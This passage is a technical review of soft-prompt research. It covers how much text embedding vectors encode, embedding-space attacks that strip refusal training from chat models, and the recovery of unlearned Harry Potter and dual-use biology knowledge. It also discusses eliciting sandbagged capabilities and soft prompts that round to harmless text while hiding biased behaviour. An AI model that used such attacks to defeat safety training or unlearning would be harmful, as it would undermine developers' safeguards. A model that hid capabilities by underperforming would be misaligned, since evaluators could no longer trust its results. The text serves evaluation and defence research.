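Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption doesn't follow from finite precision. They offer a weaker assumption, that deleting or duplicating a small enough share of the tokens never changes the output. They regard this as trivially true for 0.001% of the tokens. But 0.001% of a 100,000-token prompt is one token, and deleting a single "not" can reverse an answer.

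Even under the Wasserstein assumption, the limit has no practical effect, because the critical length calculated with the constants for Llama-3.2-1B is more than 10^10,000 tokens. Meyer and colleagues illustrate the result by training models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then testing them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short strings and fell abruptly beyond a length that differed between models. The limit can't explain these failures, which occurred at lengths that fit in a model's context window. More likely, the models had not learned to copy strings longer than those in training.

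### What one vector can hold

Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text a single vector can encode. For each text length, they trained a separate vector for each of 50 book passages, for up to 5,000 steps. They counted a length as reached if the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly under teacher forcing. One vector encoded 80 tokens in Pythia-160M, 512 in Llama-3.2-1B and 1,568 in Llama-3.1-8B. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reached 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector.

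Llama-3.1-8B also reached 1,568 tokens on fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, when its training was over. The result therefore doesn't depend on the models having seen the text in training, although they may have seen the books.

The 99% criterion is a more serious problem, because one wrong token can make all the later ones wrong when the model generates text on its own. Tarasov and colleagues repeated the 1,568-token test with Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was 99.96% under teacher forcing but only about 40% under greedy decoding, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, because most passages came out either almost completely right or almost completely wrong. The few errors under teacher forcing tend to fall on the first or second token, where they can affect nearly the whole passage.

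Tarasov and colleagues therefore built up the target one token at a time. They first trained a vector to produce the opening token, then added each new token only once the model reproduced everything so far without error. Each stage started from the previous vector. With this method, the model exactly reproduced 1,438 tokens on average under greedy decoding, and 1,697 when they confined the search to a subspace. So the original figure is about right, although the original vectors often fail when the model generates text on its own.

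How many tokens a vector can select also depends on the rest of the network. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained what was left. One vector could then select 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four and 625 with eight, compared with 774 in the full model. The limit from counting bits is the same in each case because the vectors have the same number of coordinates, but the measured capacity changes more than sixfold.

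The number of tokens is a poor measure of how much a vector contributes, because a language model can predict much of an ordinary text without it. Kuratov and colleagues also tested sequences of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000, and one vector in Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 792 tokens of this random text. They computed the information gain, which is the number of bits needed to specify the text using the model's predictions alone, minus the number needed when the model also has the vector. The gain averaged 4,541 bits on random words and 4,866 on book passages, a difference of only about 7%, although one vector could reproduce twice as many tokens of the book passages.

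A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most about 17 bits, so 4,541 bits equal about 268 freely chosen tokens. That is far fewer than 792 because the tokenizer splits many dictionary words into several tokens, and the later pieces of a word are easier to guess than the first. Measured in bits, using dictionary words overestimates capacity about threefold, more than the slight overestimate that Kuratov and colleagues say is possible.

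By this measure, one vector position in Llama-3.1-8B is equivalent to about 268 token positions. The figure is an average over texts, with a standard deviation of 759 bits, so it can't be assumed to hold for any particular text. A very short token prompt, such as the title of a famous poem, can produce some long texts. A vector may fail to produce others because the model ranks a single correct token second, even though the vector has supplied nearly all the required bits.

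The vector consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Each bit of control over the random words therefore took about 14 bits of input.

### Bits in and bits out

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured the same kind of ratio for attacks on existing prompts. He started from a prompt of random tokens and changed only the first *a* embeddings, adding a freely chosen vector to each. The target was a string of *t* random tokens. He defined the attack's reach as the target length at which the share of target tokens the model predicted correctly after 300 optimization steps fell to one half. An earlier version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), reported control over up to 1,000 tokens.

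The reach grew roughly in proportion to the number of vectors. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 124 tokens for one vector, 262 for two, 510 for four and 910 for eight. Fort also trained a single vector to work in several prompts at once, with a different target for each. With eight prompts, the reach fell to 17 tokens per prompt, but the total was 134 tokens, about the same as for one prompt. The vector seems to control a fixed total number of target tokens, whether the attacker chooses one long target or several short ones.

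To compare models, Fort divided the number of bits in the attack vectors by the number of bits in the target tokens they controlled. He gives a range of about 16 to 25 input bits per output bit and calls it remarkably stable across model families. His five Pythia models fall between 15 and 25, although they differ 40-fold in size. The ratios for the other three models were higher, at 29 for a small model trained on children's stories, 27 for Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and 49 for Phi-1.

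Fort then attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens. Starting with prompts of 40 random tokens, he went through the first *a* positions in turn, tried every vocabulary token in each, and kept the one that made the target most probable. He had to replace about 12 tokens to force one chosen output token, 17 to force two and 33 to force four, an average of about 8.3 prompt tokens per output token. Prompt and output tokens have the same number of bits, so this is also 8.3 input bits per output bit. The vector attack on the same model needed 21.7.

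| Attack on Pythia-70M | Output tokens per position | Input bits per position | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing tokens | 0.12 | 15.6 | 8.3 |
| Adding vectors | 24.2 | 8,192 | 21.7 |

A vector position was about 200 times as powerful as a token position, but it also had 525 times as many bits. Per bit, tokens were 2.6 times as effective. Fort considers this a close match for such a simple theory and says it makes sense that tokens are more efficient, since the model trained on tokens and never saw arbitrary vectors. The difference may also come from his assumption that all 16 bits of each number in the vector matter. If only about six did, the two kinds of attack would be equally efficient.

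This comparison covers one small model from 2023, and its token prompts were tested only on targets of up to four tokens, so the close match may not extend to larger models. But it suggests that for exact strings, vectors have an advantage mostly because they offer more choices at each position. It gives no evidence that a bit of vector input provides better access to the model's behavior than a bit of token input.

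Counting also shows that at least a twelvefold part of the 200-fold difference is an existence gap, which no token search could remove. One token can fix at most one random output token, or about two under Fort's criterion, which accepts a target when half of it is right, while a vector fixed 24. The remaining factor of at most about 17 may be partly a search gap. Fort's token search chose the token at each position once and never revised it, so a better search might well need fewer than 8.3 tokens per output token.

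### Exact strings and broad behaviors

All these limits concern exact strings, but most safety questions are about broader kinds of output. Someone who wants a model to explain how to pick a lock doesn't need a particular sequence of 500 tokens. An enormous number of texts would work, and the model supplies the wording and the knowledge.

The number of bits a prompt needs depends on how many alternatives it selects from. Selecting one of all possible 500-token strings takes about 8,500 bits with Llama 3's vocabulary. If a checker instead sorts the outputs into 1,000 kinds, such as refusals, recipes and lock-picking instructions, selecting one kind takes about 10 bits, which is less than a single token carries. Counting therefore can't establish an existence gap when the target is one of these kinds, even for one-token prompts.

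Whether some token prompt makes a given model comply depends on the model's weights, so the count can neither establish nor rule out such a prompt. V^m is the largest number of outputs that token prompts could produce, and all of them might be refusals.

A large capacity for exact strings may also be a poor measure of useful control. Tarasov and colleagues trained a vector to reproduce the text of a test question, then placed it in front of that same text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41% (chance is 25%). On MMLU, where the model had to write out its answer, it gave almost no valid answers. A random vector in the same place did little harm, so the damage came from the vector's training. They traced the damage to the first few layers, since accuracy recovered when they stopped those layers from attending to the vector.

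A single vector can easily encode the answer to a question in a capability test, so a correct output may come from the vector rather than from the model's own knowledge.

When the target is an exact string, such as a command that an AI agent will execute, a token prompt can match a vector by being longer. Matching the 4,541 bits of one vector in Llama-3.1-8B takes at least 268 tokens, or roughly 200 English words. A prompt that spells out the string and asks the model to repeat it is longer than this minimum but needs no search. A model with safety training may refuse to repeat a harmful string, and the attacker then has to find another prompt that is long enough. The existence gap between one vector and one token doesn't protect a system whose users can type several pages.

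## Experiments that optimize input embeddings directly

Attacks on trained models usually aim to elicit a kind of answer rather than an exact string. In an embedding-space attack, the attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and optimizes a soft prompt until the model produces output that its developer trained it to withhold. Researchers also use this method to test whether a model still has knowledge that it no longer shows, but they have to rule out that the answer came from the optimized vectors rather than the model's weights.

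### Attacks on refusal training

The main early study is *Soft Prompt Threats*, by Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024). They placed a few free vectors after a harmful request and adjusted them by gradient descent to make an affirmative opening to the reply more probable. They left the request's embeddings unchanged, because changing those risked fitting the opening so closely that the text after it degraded. The model generated the rest of the reply as usual, so the optimization did not specify that text.

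The attacks targeted four models with about 7 billion parameters each: Meta's Llama 2 chat model, Vicuna (a chat model built on Llama 2), Mistral, and LlamaGuard, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. Llama 2 was the hardest test. The Mistral version was a base model without safety training, and LlamaGuard normally outputs a safety label rather than a refusal.

An individual attack fits a new soft prompt to each request, while a universal attack fits a single soft prompt to many requests by minimizing their average loss. Schwinn and colleagues trained universal attacks on a quarter of a set of 520 requests and tested them on the rest. On Llama 2, the final soft prompt worked for 90% of the unseen requests when it had one vector, but only 67% when it had twenty. On the other three models, it worked for 84% to 98%.

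When the same requests were used for training and testing, extra vectors raised the rate on Llama 2 from 79% to 96%. On unseen requests, extra vectors lowered the rate, which is a sign of overfitting. Soft prompts from earlier in the optimization also did better than the final one.

They also compared the universal attack with fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Fine-tuning Llama 2 to drop its refusals reached 88.8% on the unseen requests. The soft prompt reached the same rate in fewer steps and with less memory, and further optimization took it to 93.6%. But the soft prompt had an advantage because its training requests came from the same collection as the test requests, while the fine-tuning data came from elsewhere. The comparison therefore shows that soft prompts can get past refusal training with little compute, but not that they are stronger than fine-tuning.

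### What the success rates count

Schwinn and colleagues generated about twenty replies per request, at intervals throughout the optimization. Their cumulative success rate is the share of requests for which at least one of these replies passes the test. For individual attacks on Llama 2, the appendix reports a rate of 89.4% with one vector, 96.7% with five and 100% with twenty. The main text reports 100% for all models except Vicuna, which can't be right for the shorter soft prompts on Llama 2.

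The first-affirmative rate considers only the first reply that contains the affirmative opening. For Llama 2 it was 53.8% with one vector and 68.5% with twenty, while the other models stayed above 93%. So even with twenty vectors, Llama 2's first reply with that opening failed for about three requests in ten, and the attack succeeded only at another point in the optimization. The cumulative rate describes the threat well when an attacker can read every reply and pick the best one, but it is a poor measure of how reliably any one soft prompt works.

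Counting a request as a success if any of its replies passes the test lets scoring errors accumulate. If the test wrongly passes 5% of failed replies, independently of each other, then with twenty replies per request, 64% of requests would count as successes even if the attack never worked.

Errors of this kind are likely because the test searched for refusal phrases, such as apologies. It counts nonsense without such a phrase as a successful attack, and a harmful reply that happens to contain one as a failed attack. The results for Mistral suggest that the second error occurred. The attacks' success rate was 97.7% in every universal attack on the full set, which corresponds to 12 failures among 520 requests. Schwinn and colleagues list 12 requests that resisted the attacks, of which eleven contain the word "illegal" and one contains "legally". The affirmative opening repeats the wording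 of the request, so a keyword list with an entry such as "legal" would mark these replies as refusals whatever else they contained.

As a second check, Schwinn and colleagues scored the replies with a classifier for toxic language. Toxicity rose significantly for Llama 2, LlamaGuard and Mistral, but not for Vicuna. The classifier mostly detects explicit language, so it misses harmful answers that are calmly worded. They didn't check whether the answers were correct, or whether the affirmative opening made the models make up more information. So the experiments show that soft prompts remove refusals, but they don't show that the replies would help anyone do harm.

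Many later studies use a language model to judge the replies. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), these judges also fail to measure robustness reliably, partly because attacks produce text unlike the text researchers used to validate the judges.

### Recovering unlearned facts

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it no longer gives certain information. In 2023, two researchers at Microsoft released a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. Schwinn and colleagues tested this model on 55 questions about the books. For each question, they prepared an affirmative opening for the model's response that didn't contain the answer, and optimized the soft prompt only to make the model produce that opening.

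| Model and method | Tries per question | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 1 | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model | 1 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, random sampling | 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, universal soft prompt | up to 100 | 25.5% |
| The same, also reading words off the middle layers | up to 100 per layer | 30.9% |
| Soft prompts and random sampling together | more than 100 | 38.2% |

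The soft prompts clearly brought back answers that the unlearned model did not give when asked directly. But the original model had only one try, so the table doesn't show that the soft prompts recovered nearly all of the original model's knowledge. Random sampling, which used no optimized vectors, did slightly better than the plain soft prompt. The soft prompt's advantage is clearer per try. Replies that began with the affirmative opening were right 9.7% of the time, compared with 3.6% for random samples.

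Their other test used TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. They trained Llama 2 on the whole set and then used two methods to make it unlearn 1% of it. They scored replies with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer. Soft prompts raised the score from 0.28 to as much as 0.53 for one method and from 0.26 to as much as 0.54 for the other. This is weaker evidence than the Harry Potter test, because a fluent sentence that repeats words from the question can score well even if its facts are wrong. Testing a model that had never learned TOFU would show how high a score is possible without knowing the answers.

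Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, repeated the approach on a newer model and more unlearning methods. They used eight methods to remove knowledge of dual-use biology from Llama 3 8B, saved several versions of each, and tested 65 models in all. One of their eleven attacks used soft prompts in the style of Schwinn and colleagues. They measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions. For every unlearning method, at least one attack raised accuracy by 8 percentage points or more.

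Several recent studies recover unlearned facts with ordinary text. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), adding Hindi filler text to prompts raised accuracy on supposedly removed content to 57.3% for the unlearning method ELM, while RMU and TAR mostly resisted the attack. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports recovering knowledge by emphasizing certain key words in the prompt, with greedy decoding and unchanged weights. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) uses a second language model to write and refine prompts, including some with role-play and false claims of authority. Filler text can't contain the answers to a test, so if adding it raises accuracy, the knowledge must have been in the model.

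### Planted or uncovered answers

Soft prompts can make a model output text it never learned. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) optimized soft prompts to make Llama 2 and Llama 3 output complete TOFU answers, and counted how many vectors this took. Llama 2 models trained on TOFU needed 2.95 vectors on average. After unlearning by seven different methods, they needed 3.06 to 3.40. The original Llama 2, which was released before TOFU existed, needed 3.07. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the results for Llama 3 were similar. A single vector could also make a model output a random 150-character string that no model could have learned.

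When the target text contains the answer, successfully optimizing embeddings to produce it is no evidence that the model knew the answer. This is expected, given how much information a single vector can hold. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, presents this finding as true of soft prompts in general. The finding doesn't apply directly to the experiments by Schwinn and colleagues, because their targets left the answer out.

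Leaving it out removes the most direct way to plant information, but information can still enter when the tester picks out the successful replies. Suppose a model knows nothing and guesses among plausible names, with a 1% chance of being right each time. In 100 tries, it will give the right name at least once for about 63% of the questions. A fair test must therefore include a model that never had the knowledge and give it the same number of tries.

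#### Questions the optimizer has not seen

Another control is to optimize the soft prompt on some questions and test it on others. Schwinn and colleagues trained on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions, and with their best soft prompt the model answered 28.6% of the remaining ones, close to the 30.9% without a split. The soft prompt is unlikely to have planted these answers, since the optimization used none of the test questions and its targets omitted the answers.

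Results on held-out questions are less convincing when the training examples include answers, because patterns in those answers can help predict the held-out ones. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) raised this problem in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, an early study of optimized vectors. They trained soft prompts to make the language model BERT complete facts, such as where a person was born, and tested them on facts about other subjects. Accuracy was 48.6%, but a simple classifier trained on the same facts, without any language model, reached 24.6%. It had learned, for instance, that organizations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA.

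Zhong and colleagues then excluded the facts that such patterns could predict. Soft prompts still did better than earlier prompts on the remaining facts, so some of their advantage probably came from knowledge already in BERT.

TOFU has a similar weakness. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on some of them. Its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly, although facts about one invented author should not help the model answer questions about another.

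#### Very short soft prompts

A shorter soft prompt can hold fewer planted answers, but limiting it to one vector doesn't rule out planting. The answer key to 1,300 four-option questions takes 2,600 bits, well below the 4,541 that Kuratov and colleagues measured for one vector. A shorter prompt did reduce overfitting in the Harry Potter test, where the model answered fewer questions with twenty vectors than with one.

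Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about token prompts. An earlier study had used a 100-token prompt to bring an unlearned model to nearly 55% on WMDP-Bio. Feng and colleagues estimate that the right answers amount to about 1,430 bits, while 100 tokens can carry about 1,500. However, the search for the prompt had used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to at most 20 bits. The prompt can therefore hardly have contained the answers to the whole test unless the information came in some other way.

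To test whether a prompt can inject knowledge, Feng and colleagues overfitted a copy of Llama-3.2-1B to the test questions, then optimized a prompt on that copy using seven questions. When they gave the original model this prompt, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge, but this one may only have made the original model better at choosing among options. The right comparison would be a prompt optimized on the original model.

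They recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may bring in. For soft prompts, the number of bits in the vectors would be a poor measure, because it far exceeds the information the optimizer can have learned about the answers. The information in the answers it saw during training is a better starting point, although gradients from a model that has the answers can leak more.

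#### Models that never had the knowledge

The most informative control runs the same attack on a model that cannot have learned the answers, most simply one with random weights. Zhong and colleagues got some correct facts out of a BERT model with random weights, and *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of factual tests, cites this among its reasons to distrust optimized prompts. Genewein and colleagues found soft prompts that made untrained transformers good at predicting coin flips. In both cases, the performance must have come from the optimization.

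But a random network differs so much from a trained one that planting might be easier or harder in it. A closer match is a model with the same design and nearly the same training data, minus the knowledge in question. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on data from which they had removed documents related to dual-use biology. They also trained a model on the unfiltered data for comparison. They then used 32 questions to optimize universal perturbations of the models' internal vectors, including at layer 0, and tested the perturbations on other questions.

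The perturbations raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions surprisingly far, but failed on a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack led the models to use general tricks for multiple-choice tests. For example, always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where chance is 25%.

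This weakens the evidence from Che and colleagues, who scored their attacks on the same benchmark. They made all their attacks universal so that success would reflect the model's abilities and not a forced answer. That prevents an attack from storing one answer per question, but not from learning how to pick options. Feng and colleagues saw a similar split with an optimized token prompt, whose accuracy was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four letters but 26.3% when they checked the text the model wrote.

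By these standards, the Harry Potter result is fairly strong. Its targets contained no answers, it generalized to unseen questions, and the model had to produce names instead of choosing letters. A comparison with a model that had never read about Harry Potter would strengthen it, especially because the model had so many tries at each question.

### Counting vectors to measure how close a behavior is

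A soft prompt can also test for a general skill instead of a single fact. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes measuring how easily a model takes up a behavior by the number of vectors needed to bring it out. For a model M, a set of examples D and a loss threshold T, the conditional distance is

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T,

where L is the loss that the model reaches with the best soft prompt of n vectors. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct token, so zero is perfect. If there is no obvious threshold, Nordby looks for saturation instead, the length beyond which another vector hardly lowers the loss.

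Nordby ran the experiments on small models from the Pythia family and computed the losses on data that the optimizer hadn't seen. The table shows results for Pythia-410M, except for chess, where the model is Pythia-160M.

| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict ordinary text | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Keep repeating a one-token string | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
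| Keep repeating a nine-token string | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Predict the token eight places ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path across a small grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict moves in chess games | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

The first row serves as a check, because the model had already trained on predicting text and a large improvement would have suggested that it normally performs below its ability. Repetition took few vectors, as expected for a skill that language models learn early. The loss on chess kept falling up to 1,024 vectors, where it reached 0.91, but the model still struggled to produce legal moves. The loss can therefore fall because the formatting improves, even when the model has gained little of the skill.

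Nordby also trained soft prompts to undo chat training in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The chat version was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text than the original. With 64 vectors for each model, the difference in loss shrank from 0.0245 to 0.0087. The chat model still tended to write dialogues, but it was more willing to comply with questionable requests. Nordby takes this as evidence that fine-tuning is often shallow.

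The measured distances are rough. Most experiments tried only the lengths in the table, so they don't establish the smallest number of vectors needed. Limited computing power also cut much of the training short, which probably explains why 64 vectors did worse than 16 on the grid. For the grid and chess tasks, a small trained network produced the vectors from information such as the players' ratings, so those counts aren't directly comparable with the ones for plain soft prompts.

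The distance also depends heavily on the search. In Nordby's experiment, one vector in Pythia-160M left a loss of 4.04 on the nine-token string, but Kuratov and colleagues encoded 80 tokens of book text in one vector with the same model. The tasks differed, since Nordby's vectors had to work after arbitrary text and keep the repetition going, but the amount of training also differed. A measured distance is therefore best read as an upper limit on the true distance.

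The measure is no use for a single known text, as Chen and colleagues' nearly equal counts show. It makes more sense for skills, where the test examples are new and the soft prompt has to work on all of them.

### When a failed search is evidence of absence

Nordby suggests that if no number of vectors produces a behavior, there may be no input that can make the model produce it. That is a reasonable guess only if the search was good. Tarasov and colleagues got better results by improving the search, which shows how far an ordinary search can fall short.

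Soft prompts may be unable to produce some behaviors even when the weights contain most of what those behaviors need, so even a perfect search that failed wouldn't show that the skill is missing. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. A soft prompt could then prepare a network for any one particular coin, but no soft prompt they trained prepared it optimally for an even mix of two coins. Changing the weights did prepare it for the mix.

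Fine-tuning is therefore a stronger check. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it the most widely used way to reveal abilities that a model hides by deliberately underperforming. The highest-rated unlearning method that Che and colleagues tested lowered Llama 3's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 70% to 26%. The best text attack raised it only to 28%, but the best attack on the model's internals or weights raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning was especially effective across all eight unlearning methods. For six of them, a single weight update added more than 25 points, and one update is too little training to teach the model much biology.

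A failed search is stronger evidence that a capability is absent the more often the search succeeds when the capability is present. Suppose presence and absence initially seem equally likely, and the search never reports a capability that isn't there. If it finds nine out of ten hidden capabilities, a failure raises the probability of absence to 91%. If it finds only three out of ten, a failure raises the probability to 59%.

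Password-locked models could help estimate this success rate. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the abilities. The same models could be used to test soft prompts, because the password's embeddings are a soft prompt that is known to work. If a search for soft prompts of that length failed, it would have missed one that exists.

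The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues come closest to a convincing case of absent knowledge. They stayed near chance on the version of the test without visible options, even under the optimized perturbations. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly restored the knowledge in models that had only learned to suppress it, but had no effect on the filtered models. Fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text affected the filtered models much less than the others. Several methods therefore failed to elicit the knowledge from the filtered models, although at least one of them had worked on models known to have it.

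This evidence concerns only what the weights store. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper into the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A soft prompt that encodes the same facts might have the same effect, so a model could give an answer under an embedding-space attack even if its weights don't store the relevant knowledge.

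## Experiments that round learned vectors to the nearest tokens

An attacker who has optimized a soft prompt can't type it into a chat window. The simplest way to turn it into text is rounding, which replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. Rounding usually destroys the effect, but other text might still reproduce it. For a soft prompt of m vectors and a vocabulary of V tokens, rounding tests only one of the V^m possible token prompts of that length, and selects it without checking the model's output.

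### Which token is nearest

Let p be a learned vector and e_v the embedding of token v. Euclidean rounding picks the token with the smallest distance ‖e_v − p‖. Dot-product rounding picks the token with the largest e_v·p. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, use the first rule, and Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, use the second. The two are related by

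‖e_v − p‖² = ‖p‖² − 2 e_v·p + ‖e_v‖².

Since ‖p‖² is the same for every token, Euclidean rounding picks the token with the largest e_v·p − ‖e_v‖²/2. Dot-product rounding leaves out the last term, so it favors tokens with long embeddings. A third rule uses cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. It depends only on direction and equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If all token embeddings had the same length, all three rules would always pick the same token.

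An invented example shows how they can differ. Suppose the prompt is a single embedding vector (x, y) and the loss is (xy − 1)². An optimizer has found (1, 1), where the loss is zero. The vocabulary has three tokens.

| Token | Embedding | Distance from (1, 1) | Dot product | Cosine | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0.8) | 1.02 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 1 |
| C | (2, 0.5) | 1.12 | 2.5 | 0.86 | 0 |

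Euclidean rounding picks token A, which has a loss of 1. Token C has a loss of 0, but it is the farthest of the three from the learned vector. The loss is 0 everywhere on the curve xy = 1, and the optimizer happened to stop at a point on it that is closer to A than to C.

Dot-product rounding picks C, largely because C is long. If all three embeddings had length 1, C would still have the largest dot product, but only by 1.21 to 1. If there were a fourth token at (3, 0), dot-product rounding would pick it instead of C, because its dot product is 3, even though its loss is 1. Neither rounding rule takes the loss into account. The failure of Euclidean rounding here shows that A doesn't work, but not whether C does.

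### Errors at several positions

Most soft prompts have more than one vector, and rounding moves all of them at once. Suppose a prompt has ten positions, each holding a single number, and the only tokens are 0 and 1. The loss is (s − 4)², where s is the sum of the ten numbers, and training has set each one to 0.4. Rounding one position to 0 raises the loss from 0 to 0.16. Rounding all ten to 0 raises it to 16, a hundred times as much as rounding one, because all the errors have the same sign. If the errors had random signs, they would partly cancel, and the average loss would be 1.6.

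Yet 210 of the 1,024 token prompts, those with exactly four ones, have a loss of zero. Rounding misses them because it chooses each token independently.

Errors combine in a less orderly way in a real model. Attention mixes the positions from the first layer on, and every later layer works with vectors that earlier errors have shifted. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* suggests that rounding also fails because the model trained only on token embeddings, so its behavior may change abruptly between them.

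Searches that return to real tokens at every step can correct some of these errors. Shi and colleagues used one to find five-token prompts for GPT-2 Large on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative. Accuracy was 66.5% without a prompt and 87.5% with the tokens of *Kubrick, "The Shining*. Khashabi and colleagues report 92.4% for soft prompts on the same model and test. The two setups differ, but some token prompts evidently achieve most of the accuracy gain of a soft prompt, even if rounding that soft prompt would not produce them.

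### Soft prompts that round to a chosen text

Khashabi and colleagues asked whether one can choose in advance the text that a soft prompt rounds to. They hypothesized that for any text, some soft prompt of the same length rounds to that text and still performs a given task almost as well as the best soft prompt of that length. The allowed gap in performance may depend on the model, the task and the prompt's length, but not on the text.

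To find such prompts, they added a distance penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = task loss + γ · ‖P − T‖² / L

Here P is the soft prompt, T the table of embeddings for the chosen text, and L the number of tokens. With γ = 0, this is ordinary soft prompt training. A larger γ keeps the vectors closer to the text but lowers accuracy. The experiments used γ = 0.01 and started each search from the text's embeddings.

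The main experiments used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks. Of the 62 chosen texts, 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random passages from the Pile, a large text collection that includes program code. After training, Khashabi and colleagues rounded each soft prompt by dot product and measured its word overlap with the chosen text using F1, which is 100% when all the words match.

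| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Relative loss | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: positive or negative review | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5: the same in five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews: topic of a news item | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj: subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC: type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

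An overlap of 94% or more generally means one word is wrong. TREC is the exception, perhaps because it is hard to train good prompts for it at all. Some of the wrong words in Khashabi and colleagues' printed examples relate to the task. For instance, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep" in a prompt for SST-5, whose lowest grade is usually called "terrible". Others, such as "Messi" in a prompt for news topics, have no obvious connection.

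Longer prompts followed the chosen text more closely. The overlap stayed below 60% with four tokens, but with 14 or more it was nearly complete, with little loss of accuracy. The hypothesis covers prompts of every length, so the four-token result counts against it, at least for this search method. The relative loss of accuracy on SST-2 fell as models grew, from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) to 0.2% in the largest (1.5 billion).

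They also repeated the experiment with accurate descriptions of each task, which they wrote themselves. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.6%, about the same as with the unrelated texts, so the soft prompts gained no advantage from being close to a correct description.

#### Why there is room for this

Under any true distance, infinitely many vectors around each token round to it. If a vector is less than half as far from a token as the nearest neighboring token is, the vector is closer to that token than to any other and rounds to it.

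This proof doesn't cover the dot product, which Khashabi and colleagues used, because the dot product is not a distance. With dot-product rounding, some tokens might have no region, for the same reason that some can never rank first in a model's output. But GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input and output, and Grivas and colleagues found no such tokens in the version they checked, so the gap probably makes no difference here.

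The proof also doesn't show what the vectors in a region do. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that these vectors can do so many different things because a deep network can turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output. The better results with larger models fit this explanation, although those models differ in more than depth.

#### What the nearest text can hide

You cannot tell what a soft prompt does by reading the tokens nearest to its vectors. Khashabi and colleagues warn that this could conceal abuse. A company might sell a soft prompt that ranks job applicants and show customers a harmless sentence as its translation, while the prompt disadvantages a minority. Customers would have to test the prompt's behavior to find the problem, and a small test might miss it.

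The experiment provides less evidence about what real tokens can do, because all the accuracies in the table belong to soft prompts, which the penalty kept near unrelated texts by design. Shi and colleagues cite the study as showing that rounding an effective soft prompt greatly lowers its performance. That inference is plausible, since an instruction for another task should be a poor prompt for sorting news. But a soft prompt that rounds to a useless text may still have the same effect as some other text.

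### How far learned vectors lie from tokens

Without a penalty, the token nearest to a learned vector is often the one it started from. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, trained soft prompts of 256 vectors to make a model imitate a version of itself that had gone through reinforcement learning. Most of the vectors ended up far from any token, but the nearest token was usually still the one they started from. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the vector for an invented word started at "thing", and "thing" remained its nearest token even in models where training had moved the vector far away.

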